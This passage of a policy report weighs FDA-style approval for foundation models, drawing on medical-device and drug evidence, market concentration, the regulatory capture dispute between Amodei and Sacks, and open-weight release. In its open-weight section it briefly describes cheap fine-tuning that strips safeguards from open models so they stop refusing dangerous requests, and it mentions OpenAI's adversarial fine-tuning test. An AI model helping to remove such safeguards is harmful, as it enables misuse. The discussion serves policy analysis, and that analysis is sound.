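| New firms | Up 600%, measured by device applications | Up 72%, measured by patents |
| Prices of medical procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Device types with price data | 3 of 12 | 15 of 56 |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change | Fell |

The 600 per cent increase started from a low base of 0.1 new firms a year for each type of device, so a device type that had attracted one new firm in a decade would now attract about seven. Applications from the firms with the least experience of FDA delays rose by about 850 per cent, and those from the most experienced firms by about 50 per cent. One would expect this difference if needing to know how to deal with the regulator were itself a barrier to entry.

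The evidence on prices is weaker. An early summary of Rogers's research, published by the Cato Institute (2023), reported a tenfold increase in new firms after moves from Class III to Class II and a 40 per cent fall in procedure prices, based on claims from one university hospital system. Rogers later used insurance claims from a much larger database and found no clear change in price for those devices, so the 40 per cent figure is out of date.

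The 32 per cent fall for the lightest class also calls for some caution, because it measures what insurers paid for whole outpatient procedures. Hospitals' purchase prices for the devices were unavailable for most of the period. Rogers also used a language model to match devices to procedures. When human coders did the matching, the fall was less than half as large, though still statistically significant.

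Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, raised other objections to an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database of adverse events gained several new sources of reports during the 1990s, shortly before many devices moved to Class I, so the figures from before and after the move may not be comparable. Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results would apply to other Class III devices, because the devices the FDA chose to move were unusual. He still accepted the study's main lesson, that a change of class can have large effects on entry.

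### What longer trials were worth

Buyers can still be better off with fewer products if they learn enough about the ones that remain. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to measure both the loss of choice and the gain in information. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open, in the United States and five European countries from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required strong evidence that a stent worked. In Europe, private certifiers approved stents and accepted smaller, cheaper trials.

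| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers in the market, on average | 4 | 21 |
| Manufacturers used by a hospital, on average | 3 | 5 |
| Stents in the market, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents used by a hospital, on average | 5 | 8 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of trial patients | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total length of trials | 28 months | 19 months |

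Stents that were sold in both Europe and the United States reached European doctors 10 months earlier on average, and the more advanced, drug-coated ones reached them 17 months earlier. Most stent models sold in Europe never reached the United States, and these made up 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors used. But the gap in choice was much smaller within a hospital, where a European doctor typically had eight models to choose from and an American doctor had five.

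To find out whether the extra American trials were useful, Grennan and Town looked at European doctors' choices while those trials were under way. European doctors could already use the stents being tested, and they could read the American results as they came out. Their use of those stents became steadier and increased over time. Their use of stents that were not in American trials did neither. The doctors apparently learned from the trials and valued what they learned. Ordinary use in hospitals taught them almost nothing, partly because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared.

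Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best. A longer trial makes a product's quality more certain, but it delays the product and may deter its maker from introducing it. In their model, the best trials lasted 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required and would have raised total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and sellers, by 3.9 to 6.3 per cent over the European rules. American policy was close to that optimum. Europe could manage with less testing because it learned from American trials at no cost.

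This is a serious challenge to the view that strict approval simply deprives people of products. It also contradicts Peltzman's result, although the two studies cover different products and decades. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the base model, a trial costs $1.6 million a month. If trials cost five times as much and some makers gave up as a result, the extra testing would not increase total surplus. The benefit also nearly disappeared when Grennan and Town assumed that trials were one-fifth as informative, or that buyers started out only half as uncertain about new stents.

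They also modelled a system in which more of the evidence was collected after a product went on sale. If doctors could learn as much from watching stents in ordinary use as from a trial, and at no cost, there would be no reason to require longer trials before sale. Total surplus would then be up to 18 per cent higher than with testing before sale alone. Hospitals would need much better records to come close to that gain.

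### When approval reached products already on sale

The studies so far mostly concern products that had not reached the market, but people would already be using many foundation models if a government introduced approval for them. The FDA has several times required approval for products already in use, and colchicine and e-cigarettes are two of the more recent cases.

Colchicine is an old treatment for gout, a painful inflammation of the joints. Several companies had long sold it for a few cents a pill without formal FDA approval. In 2006 the FDA started a programme to bring such drugs under review. According to Healio's *FDA’s Unapproved Drug Initiative decreased market competition* (2021), the programme offered the first maker to win approval for an old drug market exclusivity, a period in which the agency would protect that maker from competitors.

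URL Pharma took up the offer for colchicine. It ran a one-week trial with 185 patients and received three years of exclusivity for its brand, Colcrys, as a treatment for acute gout, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020). The company also sued to remove the other versions from the market. In October 2010 the FDA told all other makers of single-ingredient colchicine pills that they needed their own approved applications (Federal Register, 2010).

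*Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* (Ly, Giuriato and Song, 2023) followed gout patients with employer-provided insurance. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011, and the patient's share rose from $7.37 to $39.49. Patients used about 27 per cent less colchicine over the following nine years, and emergency visits for gout rose by about 40 per cent. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain some of the extra visits. Those changes are unlikely to explain the price rise, which came as soon as the rivals left the market.

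Reports of the price per pill differ because they cover different buyers and dates. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a review of earlier research, cites a rise from $0.09 to $4.85, about 54 times the old price. For Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, RheumNow gives a rise from $0.24 to $4.20 after adjusting for inflation and rebates, about 18 times the old price.

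The FDA had reasons to act. It had linked 169 deaths to colchicine over 40 years, according to HCPLive's *Price for Ancient Remedy Skyrockets Following FDA Approval*, and an official said that URL Pharma had spent tens of millions of dollars on the data. The trial also showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high one, with fewer side effects. But the new label's warnings against dangerous combinations with other drugs seem to have had little effect. A study reported by Medical Xpress (2015) found that doctors prescribed those combinations as often as before.

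The Rheumatologist reports that FDA officials told American rheumatologists they had hoped more makers of colchicine would complete the approval process. But a second maker would have had to pay for its own trials or wait for the first maker's exclusivity to end. Colchicine was an extreme case. Across the wider programme, RAPS reports, researchers found that a drug's lowest average wholesale price rose by a median of 37 per cent around the time of the FDA's action or an approval, and that shortages became more frequent and lasted longer.

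The FDA gave no e-cigarette company such protection, and it left products on the market while their makers applied. It began regulating e-cigarettes in 2016, when thousands of small manufacturers and shops were already selling devices or mixing their own liquids. To win authorisation, a maker had to show that its product was appropriate for the protection of public health. In practice, this meant showing that the benefit to adults who switched from smoking outweighed the risk to young people who might take up nicotine.

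Applications were due in September 2020. The FDA said that more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products, partly because each combination of flavour and nicotine strength could count as a separate product. It rejected most of them, often because the applicant had no adequate study showing that its flavoured liquids helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 products from four companies. Three of them, the makers of Vuse, NJOY and Logic, belonged to large tobacco groups. The fourth, Juul, applied in 2020, was refused in 2022 and won authorisation in 2025. It kept selling its main products throughout, which a firm with less money and fewer lawyers might not have been able to do.

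Consumers could still buy more than the 39 authorised products. Unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China and often in sweet or fruit flavours, became widely available and took a large share of sales. The FDA sent warning letters, sought fines and seized shipments, but many shops kept selling the products. The rule shut many small domestic makers out of the legal market without keeping unreviewed products away from users. Firms that followed the law had to compete with importers that ignored it and paid nothing for review.

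### Cheaper copies after 1984

Generic drugs show that approval can coexist with low prices. Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 usually had to provide its own evidence that the drug was safe and effective, even if the patent had expired. That could mean repeating trials whose results were already known. Many off-patent drugs had no generic competitor.

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 removed most of this duplication. A generic maker can now rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. It still has to show that its product has the same active ingredient as the original and delivers it to the bloodstream at about the same rate and in the same amount. Generics filled about a fifth of American prescriptions in 1984 and fill about nine in ten today. Prices usually fall substantially once several makers compete.

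The law also compensated the companies that paid for the original trials. They could recover part of the patent time lost to testing and review, and generic makers could not use their evidence for a time. Colcrys's three years of exclusivity came from these provisions. The same law thus helped make many drugs cheap and colchicine, an old drug, expensive. The results differed mainly because colchicine already had several competitors, while for most drugs exclusivity delayed competitors that did not yet exist.

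More recent evidence also suggests that easier approval for copies lowers prices. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the changes that accompanied the 2017 renewal of the FDA's generic drug fees, after which many more generics entered the market and consumer prices fell. In its economic model, easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but consumers gain more from the extra competition than they lose. Generics still need FDA approval before sale, and the saving comes from letting the second firm use the first firm's evidence. A regulator can therefore seek lower prices while keeping its power to refuse approval.

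### Which findings carry over to foundation models

The effect on entry is the most likely to carry over to foundation models. It appears in drugs and devices across several decades, and it follows from fixed compliance costs and delay, which approval of models would also involve. The effect may differ in size, however. Rogers studied the removal of review from established devices, whose makers had often spent years learning how to deal with the FDA. Under a new system for AI, even the largest developers would be new to the process, although they could hire experienced staff more easily than smaller ones.

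Stern's finding about unclear rules probably applies more strongly to AI, since no regulator has settled standards for judging a foundation model. If approval covered only the largest models at first, the leading companies would apply first and face the most uncertainty about what the regulator required. Small developers that came under the rule later might then find approval easier, provided that the regulator published what it had learned.

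Other findings depend on patents. A drug or device patent runs from the date of filing, so a long review uses up part of its term. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of Europe's stricter device rules, cites an economic model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent. A foundation model usually loses its value because better models appear, and a regulator cannot make up for time lost to review by extending a patent. Delay could therefore be harder to compensate for in AI than in medicine.

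Colcrys became expensive because the government protected one seller and removed the others. An AI regulator could require approval without granting exclusivity to anyone, and a developer with several approved rivals would have little room to raise its price. Prices could still rise for a while in the same way if the regulator approved one model for a particular use and ordered the rest off the market before reviewing them. It could avoid this by letting existing models stay available until it had decided on each one, unless a model posed an urgent danger.

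Insurance also made it easier to charge so much for Colcrys. Patients paid only about a fifth of the new prescription price, and Ly and colleagues noted that their use of the drug fell less than one might have expected. Most people and businesses that buy access to an AI model pay the whole price and can often switch to another model, so they would probably resist a large increase more than gout patients did. For the same reason, the price changes that Rogers found in insurance claims are a poor basis for predicting changes in subscription or API prices.

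Trials on human patients cause much of the delay in medicine. In Grennan and Town's data, the extra months in American trials went mainly to recruiting more patients. An AI developer can run thousands of automated tests at once, so approval would not have to take years. But a test of how a model affects people over time, such as whether it makes students learn less, would need human subjects and could be as slow as a drug trial.

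It is less clear whether such tests would be worth their cost. In Grennan and Town's model, testing is more valuable when buyers are very uncertain about a product's risks, as they are with new foundation models. But extra testing has almost no benefit in the same model when the tests reveal little, and current AI tests are much worse at predicting harm in use than a large stent trial is at predicting whether an artery will stay open. Also, specialists who read trial results chose the stents, while many chatbot users will never look at its test results. The stent study supports testing that gives buyers new information, and a regulator would first have to show that its tests could do that.

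AI developers can learn more after release than stent makers can. A company that serves a model through an API can record how people use it, look for misuse and change the model within days. A shorter review followed by close monitoring is therefore more attractive for AI than it was for stents. This approach would work less well for open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's knowledge.

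Rogers's reassuring results on safety should not carry over to foundation models. For devices that moved from Class III to Class II, the estimated effect on safety was harmful until the type of device was about 30 years old, and beneficial after that. For moves from Class II to Class I, the effect became beneficial at about 63 years. By those ages, makers and regulators had usually learned how a device tends to fail. Foundation models are far younger, and their developers are still discovering new kinds of failure. Rogers's work is good evidence that lighter review brings in more small firms, but it does not show that lighter review of foundation models would be safe.

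The e-cigarette case probably does apply to foundation models, because it depends on enforcement rather than on anything specific to medicine. Customs officers can seize a shipment of disposable e-cigarettes, but a user who wants an unapproved model may only need to download a file or open an account with a foreign service. If many users did so, small domestic developers would face both the cost of approval and competition from unapproved models.

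## Would approval concentrate the foundation model market further?

In medicine, stricter approval has usually meant fewer new firms. Approval might change little among developers of the most advanced foundation models, because the price of computing power already keeps most firms out. It could matter much more to companies that make smaller models or build on other companies' models. Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, could therefore rise mainly in that part of the industry.

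### The market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI lead the field. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) called them the four biggest AI labs when their leaders all endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also train large models, and start-ups such as Thinking Machines compete on a smaller scale.

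In a proposal for regulating frontier AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, counted five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. It put the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Future Society's figure of about €2 billion for its largest model is in the same range.

A market with few firms can still be competitive. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, and OpenAI have repeatedly overtaken each other within months. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. So without an approval requirement, a new company could become a leader, but only with enormous outside investment.

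Some of the concentration lies outside model development. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that developers depend on cloud computing and web data, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. A few large technology companies dominate these markets. A start-up may have to rent computers from one of its competitors, whether or not a regulator reviews its model.

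### Which newcomers would notice the cost

The table compares two possible review costs with four development budgets. The $1 million review is close to The Future Society's estimates for the EU, while the $10 million review allows for deeper audits and better security. The budgets are illustrative, though the largest falls within the Carnegie Endowment's range.

| Developer | Development budget | $1 million review | $10 million review |
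|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier challenger | $2 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Well-funded firm below the frontier | $200 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Maker of a small model | $5 million | 20% | 200% |
| Downstream developer that fine-tunes a model | $200,000 | 500% | 5,000% |

Waiting for approval would cost a frontier challenger far more than the tests, which would be a minor expense. If it spent $2 billion a year on staff and computers, a 90-day wait would cost about $490 million, minus the value of any useful work they did in the meantime. With no older models to sell, the challenger would need investors to fund it during the wait and accept the risk of a refusal. But it would probably apply after the leaders and might get a faster decision, as later applicants did in medical devices.

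The effect on developers of small models depends mostly on whether they need approval, and most proposals exempt them by setting a compute threshold. Exempt developers might gain, since they could release new versions while the leading developers waited for approval. New competition is also most likely to come from this group. Carpenter and Ezell expect that more efficient algorithms, and better ways to improve a model after its main training, could bring many smaller organisations into foundation model development. If the regulator lowered its threshold in response, these organisations would have to pay for review just as they became serious rivals to the leaders.

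Downstream developers already include well-known companies. Thinking Machines and the coding start-up Cursor both took Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The article takes these examples from Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. He was objecting to the labelling of Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property, not to an approval system. If a regulator treated each modified model as a new product, a company that made 50 custom models a year at $200,000 each would spend $10 million on development and $50 million on even the cheaper reviews. If the original model's approval covered them all, as it mostly would under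 the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, the company would pay nothing directly, but it could still suffer if approval left it with fewer models to build on.

### The case that approval protects incumbents

People who oppose approval on these grounds point to more than the price of tests. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug review, argues that large firms can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams and can survive a delayed release, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. It adds that investors therefore put less money into newcomers, so some companies never start. The essay says that "paperwork favors the powerful" and cites drug approval, a process that mostly large companies manage to complete.

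Vice President JD Vance similarly warned in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warns in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could produce an oligopoly, a market controlled by a few firms. His warning carries some weight because he has invested in Anthropic and should profit if the rules protect it. But he also runs a venture capital firm, and its other companies might lose from the same rules.

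The critics have a precedent in American aviation. For 40 years an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to enter the market, and the Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The Board judged whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Safety certification was separate. When Congress ended the Board's control over entry in 1978, many new airlines started flying even though they still had to pass safety checks. The precedent is therefore a strong reason to keep an AI regulator from considering whether the market needs another model, but weaker evidence against a safety review.

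Defenders of regulation reply that AI was concentrated before anyone required approval. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an August 2026 post on X that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because more computing power produces better models. He thinks open-weight models help only partly, since whoever has the most chips can get the most out of those models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, and that the car industry became concentrated mainly for reasons other than regulation.

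Neither of Kahn's examples closely resembles FDA-style approval. A restaurant inspector follows a familiar checklist, while a reviewer of a new model would have to judge unfamiliar evidence. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards.

Amodei's point is stronger, but it explains today's concentration and leaves open whether approval would add to it. In a market with so few firms, one missing entrant makes a large difference. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If approval discouraged a fifth firm that would have matched the other four, the index would be 25 per cent higher than without the rule. In a market of 100 equal firms, discouraging one more firm of the same size would leave the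 index only 1 per cent higher. The few firms with the money to challenge the leaders therefore matter a great deal to competition, even though the cost of tests would be a small burden for them.

### What the EU's data protection law did to competition

The best evidence from the digital economy concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR required app developers to ask users before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains that developers also had to let people see, correct and erase their data.

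Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. In their economic model of the market, long-run app use and consumer surplus (the benefit people get beyond what they pay) were about a third lower with GDPR than without it.

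Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study probably overstated the number of apps that left because of the law, since it lacked a key variable and a control group of similar apps that the law did not affect. Without that group, any other change in the store around May 2018, such as a clean-up by Google, could look like an effect of the GDPR. The same weakness affects the estimate for new apps. The direction of both effects is plausible, but "a third" and "half" are best read as upper estimates.

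A fall in the number of apps does not by itself show that large companies gained. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured concentration directly, by recording which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase occurred among vendors that use personal data.

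In an earlier version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues found that vendors owned by Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. They attributed the change to websites' choice of vendors rather than to visitors refusing consent. This suggests that regulation could favour large firms even if small ones can afford to comply, because customers who worry about breaking the law may stay with suppliers they already know. In the 2022 version, they found that overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, but that the change persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

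Under the GDPR, a website had to judge for itself whether a little-known vendor was safe to use. A regulator would already have judged an approved model, so a hospital might trust a small developer that it would otherwise have avoided. That would depend on how much buyers trusted the tests behind the approval.

The GDPR also differs from approval in ways that make it hard to say whether its effect on apps overstates or understates the likely effect of approval. The GDPR did not make developers wait for a decision before launch or let regulators refuse an app at that stage, so approval could keep firms out more completely. But the GDPR applied to businesses of all sizes and restricted the use of data that many apps earned money from, while a safety review of the largest models would do neither. Cheap apps with few users are also a poor comparison for a frontier model that costs a billion dollars.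 They are more like the small custom models that downstream developers make, so the app study is better evidence about those developers than about OpenAI.

### Does approval need an oligopoly?

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the feasibility of an approval system may depend partly on the market being an oligopoly, though they say nobody has proved this mathematically or from data. A regulator can assign a permanent team to watch each developer if there are four, but it would probably miss some if there were 400, especially if they trained their models in small data centres.

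Medicine only partly supports the suggestion. The FDA deals with many companies, but far fewer compete to treat any one disease, so each group of the agency's specialists can follow its own part of the industry. Foundation models are harder to divide this way because the same model may write software, answer medical questions and help a chemist. A regulator could divide its staff by type of risk instead, but then every developer would have to deal with every team.

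If the regulator does need the number of firms to stay small, it has a reason not to welcome new ones, even if officials don't intend to protect existing firms. An agency with too few reviewers would either exempt small developers, which would help them, or let applications queue, which would hurt small developers most. The cost of approval would also discourage entry, which could help keep the number of applicants manageable. If cheaper training brought in many new developers anyway, the system would become harder to run as the market became more competitive.

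Having only a few applicants may make approval easier to administer but harder to keep independent. The regulator would depend heavily on the same few companies for most of its information, much of its fee income and many of its experienced recruits. Any one of them could also threaten to release its model abroad.

The example of banking suggests that regulators can closely supervise a large number of firms if the government pays for enough staff. The United States had more than 4,000 banks in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners that year, and that regulators track hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. An AI regulator would need far fewer people, but it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

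### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules, or their enforcement, to their own advantage. Sacks has several times accused Amodei of seeking it. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Sacks called the idea of a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Sacks said the agency would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China.

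Amodei set out his first plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps:

- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, much like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

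Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that the second step raised legal difficulties and would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down but should not ask for anything in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he rejected both suspending antitrust law to let them "form a cartel" and replacing product liability with an approval process. He also questioned the independence of METR, an AI evaluation organisation that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and antitrust law may forbid an agreement to prevent this.

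Amodei's plan of 30 November relied more on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. It still opposed a general pause. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. This comes close to FDA-style approval, although a government with the power to block releases might not require permission for every one. The wait itself would restrict how developers used the model internally.

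Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture too. He wrote that large laboratories with a single family of models could absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" in businesses. His description would be fair if such a law covered every developer, but Amodei has proposed covering only the leading ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if their developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small firm that fine-tuned a model for an insurance company would be exempt. Sacks's objection would become much stronger if lawmakers dropped the revenue test or extended the law to smaller models, which VandeHei and Allen note also worry safety advocates.

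The main provisions could help or hurt a leading developer, as the table shows.

| Provision | Possible gain for a leader | Possible loss for a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests and audits | Smaller rivals under the same rule pay a larger share of their revenue | Modest costs and some disclosure |
| Power to block releases | A refusal could remove a rival's model | A refusal could stop its own best product |
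| Wait before a new model helps build the next | The other leaders slow down too | Exempt and foreign rivals can catch up |
| Embedded evaluators | Customers may trust it more | Outsiders see its mistakes and secrets |
| Permission to agree on pace | Less need to spend heavily on the race | It gives up the chance to pull ahead |

In the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 90-day delay to a release cut yearly profit from $12 billion to $9 billion. To make up the difference, the company would need to earn a third more profit in the remaining nine months, which is a lot to expect from the absence of a few small rivals. The loss would be much smaller if all its serious rivals had to wait as well.

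Amodei's statements show both sides of this. In August he wrote that slowing the best models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps challengers, including those with open weights. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both can be true if the leading labs keep their positions relative to one another while the firms below them catch up. But the leaders would keep those positions partly because none of them could race ahead, which is close to what Sacks means by a cartel.

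Some evidence counts against the view that Anthropic mainly wants to burden smaller competitors. Amodei says the company objected when SB 1047, a proposed California law, set a lower exemption limit than the $500 million in the later SB 53. A firm that wanted to load costs onto start-ups would have welcomed the lower limit. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also opposes any weakening of liability, writing that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. That would deny Anthropic protection from liability, one of the most valuable things an incumbent can get from regulation, and it answers one of Sacks's objections from September.

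Anthropic has also accepted some delays before any law required them. It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone, as one would expect whether the company fears losing ground by acting alone or cares mostly about its rivals. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected rules that protect the company, or thought that more caution made a disaster less likely, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

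The other large companies are divided. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, Ramzanali and Lenhart report, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Meta's opposition is hard to explain if approval would favour all big companies. It fits a narrower suspicion, that regulation would favour whoever is ahead when it begins, because Meta is still trying to catch up with the leaders.

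If Anthropic began losing customers to a cheap rival below the threshold, its response would be a better test of its motives. The charge of capture would look much stronger if the company then asked for a lower threshold without new evidence that the rival's model was dangerous, and weaker if it kept supporting the exemption and published test methods that smaller firms could use.

Sincere motives would not prevent capture once the regulator was at work. FINRA enforces laws that Congress wrote, under the supervision of a government agency, yet Ramzanali and Lenhart cite critics who doubt that it polices brokers adequately. An AI body that the leading developers funded and staffed, with no law or agency above it, could write tests that suited their models and leave a newcomer with a different design to prove the tests wrong.

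## Could open-weight release survive an approval requirement?

Open-weight models let newcomers enter the market without training a large model from scratch, but they are a poor fit for FDA-style approval. Nobody can recall released copies, anyone can modify them, and the developer may earn nothing from the model to pay for a review.

Open-weight release could probably survive if the regulator assessed how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already download, and if someone other than the publisher could pay for the review. Otherwise, the main effect of an American rule might be to remove American open models.

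### Who would apply?

Suppose a university group trains a model that summarises medical records in a dozen languages. Training costs $2 million, mostly covered by donated computer time. The group wants to publish the weights on Hugging Face so that hospitals can use the model without sending records to an outside company.

Before release, the group is the obvious applicant because it knows how it made the model. But a $1 million review would cost half as much as making the model, and the group expects no profit to cover even a cheap review. The money would have to come from a grant, a sponsor or the government.

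If someone does pay and the regulator approves the model, 20,000 people might download it in the first month. The maker of an approved drug has to report adverse events, but the group would struggle to do the same because it cannot see what people do with the model after they download it. If a hospital abroad finds that the model invents drug doses, the group can correct the version on its own page, but hospitals that already have the faulty version may never hear about the correction.

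A stranger then downloads the weights, trains them further over a weekend for $300, and publishes the result pseudonymously under a new name. The new version writes better software and no longer refuses dangerous requests. The university did not make this version and may not know it exists. The regulator may be unable to find the stranger, and few people would pay $1 million for approval of a model they made in a weekend and are giving away. The regulator could let the original approval cover every modified version, but it would then be vouching for models it had never tested.

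An approval requirement would need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new product. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This spares almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, but a cheap change can still be dangerous. In a November 2026 House Homeland Security Committee report, the chairs of two US House committees wrote that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model. A rule based on what the modified model can do would catch such a change only if somebody tested every version. People also merge the weights of several models, and a merged model has no single original whose approval could carry over to it.

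Finally, a cloud company offers the stranger's version through an API, and a software firm builds it into a program for clinics. The cloud company is easy to find and has revenue, so it could apply for approval. But it may host hundreds of models and earn little from most of them. If each one needed approval, it would probably keep the popular models and drop the rest. The clinics might not know which model they were using, and a clinic that ran the weights on its own computer would not use a host.

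Customers have already used a model without being told what it was built on. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports that Cursor launched its Composer 2 model to more than a million daily users in March 2026. Cursor disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi (Nextgov, *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). Yuskeselieva argues that cloud services hide the duties in an open model's licence from customers, even though those duties formally remain in force. Customers could likewise lose sight of an approval's conditions unless the law required every host and downstream developer to pass them on.

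### Why irreversible releases may need the most review

One argument for having a regulator review open releases is that if it wrongly approves a dangerous open-weight model, the harm can continue until people find a defence or attackers move on to something better. Grennan and Town's stent model supports this argument, since longer testing before sale was better in that model when little could be learned from later use, as would be true of open weights.

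The review would also have to be more demanding. A tester cannot rely on a model's refusals if users can remove them, so the regulator would need to know how dangerous the model becomes after a capable attacker has modified it. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and found that the model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model. Such a test is feasible, at least for a company with OpenAI's staff and computers, but the university group would probably have to pay someone else to run it.

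The two committee chairs give recent evidence for early review. In September 2026, they write, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The US standards agency, NIST, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

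The chairs also cite press reports about break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it does not show that the attacker would have failed without one.

### Counting only the added risk

Kapoor and co-authors set out the opposing case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that an analyst should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

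1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examined whether earlier studies of misuse showed that open models add risk beyond existing technology, and found the research too thin to establish the added risk. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also weighed marginal risks and benefits in its 2024 report on open weights. It recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

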